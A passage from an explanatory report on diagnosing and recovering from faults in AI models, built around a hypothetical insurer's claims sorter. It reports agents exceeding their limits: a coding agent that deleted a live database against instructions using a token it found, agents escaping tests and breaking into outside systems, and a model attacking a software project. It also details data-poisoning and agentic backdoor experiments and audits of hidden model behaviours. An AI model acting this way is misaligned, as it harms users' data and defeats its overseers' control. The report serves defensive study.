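The W's and b's are the autoencoder's weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first line calculates how strongly each feature is present, the second keeps only the strongest, and the third approximately reconstructs the original activations from them. Training adjusts the weights to make ĥ as close to h as possible. The robot study used 2,048 features and kept 64 at a time. Because so few can be active at once, each feature tends to capture a pattern that recurs across many inputs.

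A person or another language model then reads the inputs that activate a feature most and labels it, for example as "water damage". Suppose a feature labelled "home-insurance page" is active whenever the sorter chooses the property team. The model may have learned the shortcut, and an analyst can test this by setting the feature to zero and checking whether the answer changes.

The insurer could do this only if it had the model's weights. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods need weights and activations, so outsiders cannot use them to study many of the most powerful models.

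### Finding and predicting failures

The evidence that these methods find hidden faults is mixed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model to have hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, and not to admit to them. An AI agent investigated each version with various tools and submitted ten guesses. Using ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used another model to write many pieces of raw text for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

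They did help in one case, a version trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat, eight with the autoencoder, and 15 with the best tools that used only the model's text. The autoencoder had revealed features about regulation and criticism of government. In other cases, it produced a relevant clue that the agent did not follow up, so a more capable investigator might have gained more from it. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours deliberately, and ordinary faults may leave different traces.

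A sensible label does not prove that a feature reflects how the model works. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained autoencoders with versions in which important parts were random. The random versions scored nearly as well for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better for changing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that the method's apparent advantage in classification shrinks in comparisons with stronger alternatives.

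Simpler uses of activations look more promising. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, trained to predict something such as whether an answer will be right. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that read the activations at the end of the instructions, before the model has written anything. If such a probe worked well, it could be used to send a difficult claim to a person before the sorter misrouted it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that probes showed promise in a blinded audit but also raised false alarms, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

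*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a clearer success with a detector that measured how unusual an agent's activations were. The detector scored an AUROC of 0.787 at recognising failed runs, better than methods based on the text or length of the transcript. Its performance also held up when the researchers replaced the simulated user, while a text-based detector fell from 0.805 to 0.547. A language model asked to judge the runs was no use because it called 99% of them failures.

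A score of 0.787 would help the insurer but would be far from sufficient. If the detector's scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged a tenth of the correctly routed claims would catch about 44% of the misrouted ones. Staff would check roughly 1,070 claims a day, which would take 89 hours, and find 88 errors. The same number of randomly chosen claims would contain about 21 errors.

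Behaviour alone can also predict failures. *FailureScope* (2026) predicted which tasks a model would fail from the record of the most similar model, with an AUROC of 0.88. A majority vote of the other models scored 0.74. The method worked poorly for some older models with little test data. The two studies used different tasks, so their scores do not show which approach is better. However, an insurer can compare its sorter with other models without access to any model's weights.

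*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability could expose faulty reasoning behind a correct answer and anticipate failures. It also argues that other researchers must be able to reproduce an interpretation, prove it wrong if it is wrong, and use it to make predictions. Much current work does not meet this condition. If an insurer is offered an interpretability report on its claims sorter, it could check the last requirement by using the report to predict which claims the sorter will misroute, then running those claims through the sorter.

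### Root causes in code and in models

In a conventional program, root-cause analysis usually ends at a line of code that a programmer can correct.

For a model, the usual substitute is to replay the incident with details changed. The insurer needs the original claim, prompt, list of teams, settings and model version. Since answers can vary, it might run the claim 100 times and find that the sorter chooses the motor team in 80. It then removes one detail, such as a mention of the garage, and runs the claim 100 more times, bringing the total cost to £1. If the sorter chooses the motor team in only ten of these runs, mentioning the garage contributed to the error.

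Removing a word can show that it changed the answer to one claim, but not why it had that effect or how many other claims it affects. This method can also miss a cause. If the claim mentions both a garage and a driveway, and either word is enough to mislead the sorter, removing them one at a time doesn't change the answer, so neither word seems to be the cause.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated a test in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. They found that the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it answered that this would harm real people. The cause remained uncertain because the model's justifications were invalid.

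Finding other affected cases is a separate job. After Claude reached the open internet during four cybersecurity tests that should have been offline, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. It could find only cases that left signs the scan looked for. An ordinary misconfiguration had caused the connection, and engineers could trace it in the usual way.

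Replay requires querying the model, and outside investigators may not have even that access. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices carrying out the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, and none of these restrictions arose because weights are hard to read.

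Some researchers are trying to make model diagnosis more like ordinary debugging. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) plants known faults in the components of a language model during fine-tuning, then uses the examples to build a tool that identifies the faulty component and the cause. Such a tool suits an organisation that has made a mistake in training its own model. It would not explain an error by a model that its developers had trained as they intended.

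### Is ordinary IT any more transparent?

An experienced IT manager might object that nobody understands a large company's systems either. Such systems may include thousands of programs, some written by people who left decades ago, and suppliers rarely show customers the source code of commercial software. Technicians at the European Central Bank suspected the wrong component in 2025, and Anthropic's engineers struggled to find a compiler fault in conventional code.

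The objection is largely right about restoring service. Operators often restart a system or return to an earlier version before they know what went wrong, and they can do the same with a model. But checking a repair is harder with a model. Once somebody has found a fault in code, they can usually say which inputs trigger it and check that the repair deals with them. With a model, the insurer can test the repair on many claims but cannot derive the full set of affected claims from the weights. Liu and Yang's experiments suggest that this is true even for small networks.

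A different objection is that doctors use some treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained its action in 1971, and they accept many treatments because trials show that patients benefit. The data in Liu and Yang's stroke study came from such a trial, which randomly assigned 19,435 patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. If trial evidence is enough to justify treating a patient, it is hard to see why an insurer should refuse to use a sorter until someone can explain it.

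The comparison justifies relying on good behavioural evidence, but it also shows how much evidence is needed. An aspirin tablet made next year will contain the same drug as the one in the trial, whereas a provider may replace a model within months. Vane's discovery of the mechanism was still useful because it helped explain why aspirin irritates the stomach. An explanation of a model might similarly help the insurer foresee side effects that its tests had missed.

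### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use models simple enough to understand directly, rather than choose between an unexplained model and a doubtful explanation. She reasoned that a separate explanation cannot match a black box completely, because if it did, it could replace the black box. Rudin also disputed the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised fields.

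Liu and Yang's stroke models suggest that simple models can predict as well as neural networks. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, had an AUROC of 0.794 for predicting both death and death or dependency. An explainable boosting machine, which lets people plot each input's contribution on a graph, scored the same. The neural networks scored 0.789 and 0.791. GPT-6 Astra's explanations of the models were accurate but had a median of 128 terms, more than a doctor could take in at a glance. This was one dataset with 25 inputs, so it cannot show that simple models always do as well.

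The insurer could therefore probably screen claims for fraud with a readable model, if the evidence is in fields such as claim size and policy age. An analyst could see how much each field contributed to a score and correct any contribution that made no sense. The model would still need monitoring, because fraudsters change their methods and a readable model can learn from bad data.

Claims written in customers' own words are harder for a readable model to handle. A model that counts words might handle "burst pipe" but would struggle with "we came home to find the kitchen ceiling on the floor." No simple model can realistically replace a language model for writing summaries, answering questions or following varied instructions.

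A language model and an ordinary program can share the work. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* describes "concept-bottleneck" models, which make predictions through intermediate concepts that people can read. Similarly, a language model could fill in three fields for each claim, such as the cause of the loss, what it damaged and whether anyone was hurt, and an ordinary program could use those fields to choose the team. The language model might still record a burst pipe as a car accident, and nobody could read the reason in its weights, but staff could see the wrong entry. If the insurer moved burst pipes to a new team, a programmer would have to change only one rule.

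## How does an organisation recover from a fault in a learned model?

Suppose the insurer discovers that its sorter has been misrouting 5% of claims instead of 2% for 21 days. It has to contain the fault, restore a working version, check that version's answers, and then repair the effects of past decisions. IT departments follow much the same order after a database fault. But with a learned model, the insurer may not know which earlier version was sound, and correcting old decisions can take far longer than restoring the service.

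### Containing the fault

Switching the sorter off would stop the misrouting, but the backlog would reach the insurer's limit of 20,000 claims in two days. Leaving it on would misroute about 300 extra claims a day. A partial stop may do less harm than either. If staff notice that the extra errors involve water damage, which a fifth of claims mention, the gateway could hold those 2,000 claims a day and let the sorter handle the rest. The insurer would then have ten days to find a repair before the backlog reached the limit. It should also copy the logs, prompt and settings before anyone changes them, because investigators will need them.

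Leach advises organisations to decide in advance who may pause an AI system, what the pause stops, and what evidence they need before restarting it, and to rehearse the pause. Several security chiefs told Leach that their tests had revealed AI services they could not stop immediately and had to isolate in stages.

### Restoring a database and restoring a model

Technicians restore a database by loading the last good backup and replaying the log of later changes up to just before the error. A model's weights are easier to copy than a database because they do not change while the model is in use. An organisation that holds the weights can confirm that a copy is exact by comparing checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents).

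Faults in Anthropic's serving software and prompts showed that a model can behave differently even when its weights are unchanged. *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* (Slater-Robins, 2026) adds retrieval data, prompts, configurations, identity systems and outside APIs to the list of things a business may have to recover. The business cannot restore some of these itself.

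| | Database | Model service |
|---|---|---|
| What to save | Data and the log of changes | Weights or version number, prompt, retrieval sources, tools, settings and serving software |
| Who can restore it | Usually the organisation | The provider, if the model is rented |
| How to check the result | Compare totals with other records | Run cases with known answers and check a sample of new ones |
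| Where to restore to | Just before the first bad entry | Before the change that caused the fault, if anyone can identify it |
| Work left afterwards | Re-enter lost transactions | Review the faulty version's decisions |

The insurer could give each tested combination of model, prompt and settings a release number, and return to the previous release when something goes wrong. But some parts, such as the list of teams, should stay current. If the insurer restored March's list along with March's prompt, the sorter would send claims to a team that closed in April.

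An organisation that rents a model may also be unable to return to an earlier version, because the provider has retired it or never offered fixed versions. The insurer could then use its saved prompt as a starting point for adapting a different model, but it would have to test the result as a new system.

### When the model learned the fault

If a prompt change caused the fault, the insurer can find when it began in the change log and restore the previous prompt. A fault that came from training data may have no start date in the log, because it could have been in the weights since before the insurer first used the model. Every version the insurer saved would then contain it.

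Data poisoning is the deliberate version of this problem. An attacker puts documents where a developer will collect them for training, often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents this takes. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean data somewhat and ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

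Training on 250 poisoned documents taught models of every size tested to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. People had generally assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison.

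The experiment is limited because its backdoor produced gibberish, which is a nuisance but is easy to notice and much simpler than a harmful action. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

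In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could occur in a normal request. It was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

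The backdoor survived, and the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. General benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor, because after the initial training the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the largest clean model 58.3%.

This attack needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. The poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, or roughly 500,000 documents. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and a rarer trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests. The figure of 250 in Souly and colleagues' study may therefore apply only to simple behaviours. Neither study trained a model near the size of the leading commercial ones, although the effect in Hu and colleagues' experiments grew with model size.

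Evidence on whether clean training removes backdoors is mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a model with a billion weights whose backdoor worked 84% of the time before safety retraining and 86% afterwards. The studies used different models and triggers, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. An insurer should not assume its provider's later training has removed whatever the model learned earlier.

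Ordinary IT has a similar problem when malicious software has been in the backups for months. Technicians can search those backups for suspicious files and reinstall programs from clean copies, but they cannot search a model's weights for an unknown trigger in the same way, because the model's mechanism is opaque.

### Retraining, fine-tuning and unlearning

The insurer is more likely to train a fault into a model by accident. Suppose it fine-tunes a downloaded model on 50,000 past claims, including 1,500 water-damage claims that a faulty web form labelled with the motor team's code. It could correct the labels and repeat the fine-tuning from the downloaded weights, which predate this fault. If the fault were in the downloaded weights, only the developer could realistically retrain the model, at great expense.

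Retraining fixes the fault only if somebody finds the bad data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that any manipulated examples left in the training set can cause the retrained model to learn the same fault. If the insurer corrected 900 of the 1,500 labels, the model would still learn from the other 600.

Fine-tuning the faulty model on correct examples is cheaper. Unlearning goes further by training the model away from examples of the unwanted behaviour. In a simple version, a program calculates

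L = error on examples to keep − error on examples to forget

and adjusts the weights to make L smaller. The model therefore gets worse at the examples to forget while remaining good at the others.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods, giving each one every poisoned example and up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. None dealt with every kind of poison as well as retraining did. When poison had reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 81.7%, further training on clean data raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. But the same method typically failed against poison aimed at particular cases, even though overall accuracy stayed competitive. The models were small by current standards, with at most 355 million weights.

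Behaviour that unlearning seems to have removed can also return. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) applied five common unlearning methods to models with 8 to 16 billion weights, then fine-tuned the models on material similar to what they had unlearned. In one test, earlier methods stopped a model from condoning animal abuse, but fine-tuning fully restored the behaviour. The common methods mostly changed patterns that the unwanted material shared with ordinary text, which fine-tuning easily restores. The paper's own method, also called RepSelect, avoids these shared patterns. After fine-tuning, its reduction in the probability of unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the earlier methods.

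A fault that has been removed can return by accident. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on an unrelated, harmless task can undo unlearning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an earlier paper in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous capabilities. That paper concluded that, like safety fine-tuning, existing unlearning methods mainly hide knowledge instead of removing it. Pruning, which removes some of a network's units, may not be a lasting repair either. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that 50 poisoned examples were enough to revive backdoors that pruning had suppressed.

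Outputs alone may not show whether a repair has removed a fault or only suppressed it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material, until the two models' outputs were almost identical. With further training, the imitator picked up the unwanted ability much faster than the model it imitated, so it had presumably kept traces of that ability. A completely new model trained on the same outputs did not acquire those traces.

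Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper compromise, which damages the unlearned model and then trains it to copy its former outputs:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random numbers

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the random numbers. At its strongest, the method was as durable as retraining on filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computing. These results came from small models and artificial tasks, though the method also helped on a more realistic test of hazardous knowledge.

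A backdoor can be particularly hard to unlearn because the usual methods require the defender to know the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and removed them one at a time. Removing a backdoor that switched the output to German, for example, also suppressed one that switched it to French. Defenders might therefore be able to remove an attacker's backdoor by planting and removing one of their own. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds, and a short period of clean training removed none of them.

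In most of these studies, somebody deliberately tries to bring the behaviour back. Nobody is trying to make the insurer's sorter misroute water claims again, so a shallow repair may be enough until the next round of fine-tuning. The insurer should add claims that exposed the fault to its permanent test set and run them after every update. If the fault returns, repeating the repair may take little work. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that 200 steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all of a removed ability, but suggested that whoever controls the weights can reapply the unlearning update each time this happens.

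### Recovery targets for correct answers

The service kept responding throughout the insurer's 21-day fault, so the clock for an ordinary recovery time objective would not have started. Leach argues that recovery objectives should separate availability from trust, and that "a system brought back online before its behavior is validated is not recovered."

The insurer could set targets like these, which are illustrative:

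| Target | Limit | In the 21-day fault |
|---|---|---|
| Extra misrouted claims before detection | 1,000 | 6,300 |
| Time from detection to verified answers | 1 working day | Depends on finding a sound version |
| Time to find and correct affected decisions | 10 working days | 117 working days for 20 people, without useful logs |

Checking that the restored model works takes longer than switching versions. The insurer might return to the previous release in ten minutes, but it would then need to check about 190 newly sorted claims to distinguish a 2% error rate from 5%. Four people could do this in four hours. Until they finished, the receiving teams could treat every new claim as possibly misrouted. The insurer should also rerun the water claims that revealed the fault, since a random sample might contain few of them.

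The recovery point objective, which concerns lost data, needs an equivalent too. The equivalent would count the decisions the sorter has made since somebody last confirmed that its answers were sound. If the insurer tests a sample every three days and the latest test fails, the suspect period begins at the last test the sorter passed, about 30,000 decisions earlier.

However, a test with 80% power would miss a rise to 5% one time in five, so the fault may have begun before the last passed test. Starting the review from the previous pass would double the work to 60,000 decisions, but the chance of two such misses in a row is only 4%. Frequent checks speed up detection and also leave fewer decisions to review.

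### Reviewing 210,000 decisions

Without regular checks or useful logs, the insurer would have to assume that any of the 210,000 decisions made in the 21 days could be wrong, and reviewing them all would take 17,500 hours. A technician can often find bad database entries with a query, but can't tell from a team code alone that it is wrong.

Logs can greatly reduce the number of claims to recheck. Suppose the insurer recorded the exact model version that handled each claim. A small sample from each version shows that the extra errors came only from a new version, which the provider had used for 30% of the requests. That leaves 63,000 suspect claims. The insurer also kept the text of each claim, and the sample shows that the new version made these errors on claims involving water damage. A fifth of the 63,000 claims mention water damage, so 12,600 remain to be checked.

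The insurer could then run those 12,600 claims through the restored version for £63 and have staff review only the ones that get a different answer.

| What staff review | Claims | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 210,000 | 17,500 hours |
| Decisions by the faulty version | 63,000 | 5,250 hours |
| Its decisions on water damage | 12,600 | 1,050 hours |
| Those that the restored version would change | About 6,300 | 525 hours |

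Twenty people could finish the shortest review in four working days, while the full one would take them 117. The rerun needs the list of teams in force on the day of each claim, or it will flag differences caused by a later reorganisation. It will also miss claims that both versions misroute, but most of those are errors the insurer would have had anyway.

Every step of this search could exclude claims that the fault affected, so the insurer should check a random sample of the 197,400 claims it set aside. An error rate of 3% among them instead of 2% would mean nearly 2,000 more misrouted claims. Detecting that difference would require a sample of about 1,400 claims, or 117 hours of work, which is a small fraction of a full review.

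The method depends on what the insurer recorded before the fault. If the log gives only the model's name, staff cannot tell which version produced each answer. If a privacy rule makes the insurer delete the text of claims after 14 days, staff cannot rerun the claims from the first week. The insurer could keep a shorter record of each claim for longer, including details such as the type of loss, the model version and the answer.

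After finding the misrouted claims, the insurer still has to repair their effects. It would probably start with claims that the wrong team rejected, then deal with those still waiting. It can reopen a claim and pay interest, but it cannot undo the weeks a family spent in a flooded house. It also has to correct its records. If the motor team closed a burst-pipe claim, the insurer's data list motor as the team that finally handled it, and the next model trained on those data could learn the same fault.

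### When an agent deletes the data

The sorter's mistakes are slow and mostly reversible, but an agent with wider permissions can do permanent damage in seconds. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Jer Crane, and its cloud provider, Railway, published accounts.

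The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, according to Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. It searched for an access token, a password that software uses, and found one in an unrelated file. The company had created that token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. One command deleted the live data and the backups stored in the same volume in nine seconds.

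The most recent backup that PocketOS could use was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

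The deleted data was later recovered, apparently in full, Tom's Hardware reported. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's account, which is that the company keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups. Its website already allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the older API route that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups too.

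The accounts differ on permissions. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full permissions. Abdelwahab replied that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The two agree on the main sequence of events, but both had an interest in where the blame fell.

The model's opacity helps to explain why nobody foresaw the deletion. The agent had been instructed in writing not to take destructive actions unless asked, but it took one anyway. The detailed confession it wrote afterwards is only weak evidence of the cause. The data could be recovered without knowing the cause because a copy had survived. The later safeguards were ordinary ones that would also have protected PocketOS from a careless employee.

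If the insurer lets an agent pay claims, it should store backups under a separate account whose passwords the agent cannot reach. PocketOS had backups, but the same command could delete them, so its usable recovery point was three months instead of the interval set by its backup schedule. The insurer should also limit what every token within the agent's reach can do, because the PocketOS agent got around the safer routes by finding a token on the user's machine. Abdelwahab is therefore too confident in saying that an agent cannot "go rogue" because Railway's newer connection for agents offers only predefined tools.

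A delay gives people time to reverse a mistake they have noticed. If the insurer held each payment for 48 hours and found a fault on the first day, it could cancel every wrong payment the fault had caused. If it took 21 days to find the fault, about 19 days of payments would already have left the bank.

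## Can people or simpler software take over?

While the insurer looks for a working version of its sorter, another 10,000 claims arrive every day. A second model could take over, but a shared fault or a broad government order might stop both. The insurer would then need to fall back on people or simpler software.

### Forms of fallback

The simplest fallback is a queue, in which the gateway stores claims until the model is working again. This costs almost nothing and sends no claim to the wrong team. But the insurer can tolerate only 20,000 waiting claims, so a queue alone is enough for only two days.

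A rules engine, a program that applies written rules, can sort some claims immediately. It might send every claim that mentions a windscreen to the motor team and leave anything the rules don't cover for a person. Staff can read and correct the rules, but they have to keep them up to date even while the model is doing the work. Rules last updated two years ago might still send burst-pipe claims to the property team after a new water-damage team has taken over those claims.

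The insurer might also have an older model, such as a small text classifier it used before renting the language model. It would probably handle varied wording better than rules, but make more mistakes than the current sorter. It should run on the insurer's own machines, so that a provider's outage does not stop it too.

In a reduced service, the insurer does less for some customers to help the most urgent ones. The claims form could ask whether anyone is hurt or unable to live at home, and staff could sort those claims first. If urgent claims make up a tenth of the total, 12 people could keep up with them while the other claims wait. Fully manual work can deal with any claim, but needs by far the most staff.

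The insurer also has to decide when to switch. Sandra Galletti and Steve Goldman of MIT point out in *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?* that a bank whose staff doubt a system's outputs may suspend the system even though it still responds. The insurer could set an error rate in advance at which it would stop using the sorter.

### A plan without people

Shelby argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby accepts this only if the firm has enough staff for the work, and those staff can still do it without the AI and practise often enough to stay ready. If the firm has not kept up the manual process, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and classes the system as irreducible, regardless of what the firm has recorded in its register.

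Galletti and Goldman have a similar concern about banks. A bank's continuity plan may list manual reviews and rerouting rules that the bank no longer has the staff or skills to use at scale. Their article is an opinion piece and does not measure this shortage, but the insurer can measure its own.

At five minutes a claim, someone who sorts for seven hours a day, allowing for breaks and questions, gets through 84 claims, so the insurer needs about 119 people. If only 30 remain, they clear 2,520 claims a day and the backlog passes 20,000 on the third day. They have gained the insurer only about 16 hours compared with leaving every claim in a queue. If the model is unavailable for 19 days, as Claude Fable 5 was in June 2026, the number of claims waiting is

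(10,000 − 2,520) × 19 = 142,120

| Fallback | Claims sorted a day | Claims waiting after 19 days |
|---|---|---|
| Queue only | 0 | 190,000 |
| 30 people | 2,520 | 142,000 |
| 30 people who now take seven minutes a claim | 1,800 | 156,000 |
| Rules for 65% of claims, 30 people for the rest | 9,020 | 19,000 |
| 119 people | About 10,000 | Almost none |

Combining rules with people keeps the delay within the insurer's limit, but may exceed its limit on errors. If the rules misroute 5% of the 6,500 claims they handle each day, compared with the model's usual 2%, they add 195 errors a day and exceed the limit of 1,000 extra misrouted claims on the sixth day. The insurer might reasonably accept more errors in an emergency, but it should set the higher limit beforehand.

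The receiving teams could provide more sorters. Only a quarter of the usual claims would be reaching them, so some of their assessors would soon run short of new work. Moving 89 assessors to sorting would bring the number of sorters to 119. They would need access to the sorting queue and some training in claims that other teams handle.

The disruption would continue after the model was restored. The model could sort the 142,000 waiting claims for about £711, but if the receiving teams can assess at most 11,000 claims a day, they would reduce the backlog by only 1,000 a day and take 142 days to clear it.

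### Do experienced people lose the skill?

These figures also depend on whether the remaining staff can still sort well. The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI can mark possible ones on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence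 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study cannot show that AI caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients also changed after Poland suspended a screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could strongly affect what they found.

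Another reason for caution is that doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%. Randomised trials have generally found that AI increases detection, so a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that some of the benefit reported in those trials came from doctors doing worse without AI. The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.

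A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted examinations that found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
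|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. The trial could have missed a modest loss, though, because it was not randomised and some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although doctors' growing experience might have hidden a loss.

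The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The insurer's staff would still be used to AI when an outage began, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors. But the doctors in both studies kept performing colonoscopies themselves, whereas the insurer's former sorters may not have sorted a claim for a year. Neither study shows what happens after a break that long.

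A closer comparison is a group of accountants whose non-AI software had automated part of their work for more than a decade. By the time they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) notes that pilots in automated cockpits also lose skills they seldom practise, particularly mental ones such as navigating and recalling procedures.

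### What short experiments measure

Trattner separates the immediate effect of taking a tool away from the lasting effect of having used it. A sorter who loses a helpful tool may be slower without having forgotten anything. To measure a lasting effect, researchers need to test people later, on new cases, and compare them with people who practised differently.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments that mostly measure the immediate effect. In one, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Former AI users solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants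 with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant, with AI users scoring 71% and the others 77%. AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect differences that already existed between them. The group without AI had just practised 11 problems unaided, so the AI users may have scored lower because they missed that practice, rather than because they lost any ability they already had. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, and an insurer's staff might try harder in a real outage.

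Other studies found no harm. Trattner cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people made decisions with AI help and did no worse afterwards. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* describes customer-service workers whose AI system suggested replies. During occasional outages, those who had used it still outperformed those who never had, which suggests that they had learned from it. A study described in *Beyond Code* (2025) found no significant overall effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban on the quantity or quality of software developers' output, though it covered only a short period.

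How much people learn from an AI system probably depends on the type of help it gives. A customer-service worker who reads a suggested reply can learn from it, whereas the insurer's sorting system returns a team code that the people who used to do the sorting may never see.

### Skills that new staff never learn

Someone who sorted claims for ten years but has become slow may need only a refresher, while someone hired after the model arrived never learned the job and needs full training. A staff list of 30 "claims specialists" does not show how many belong to each group.

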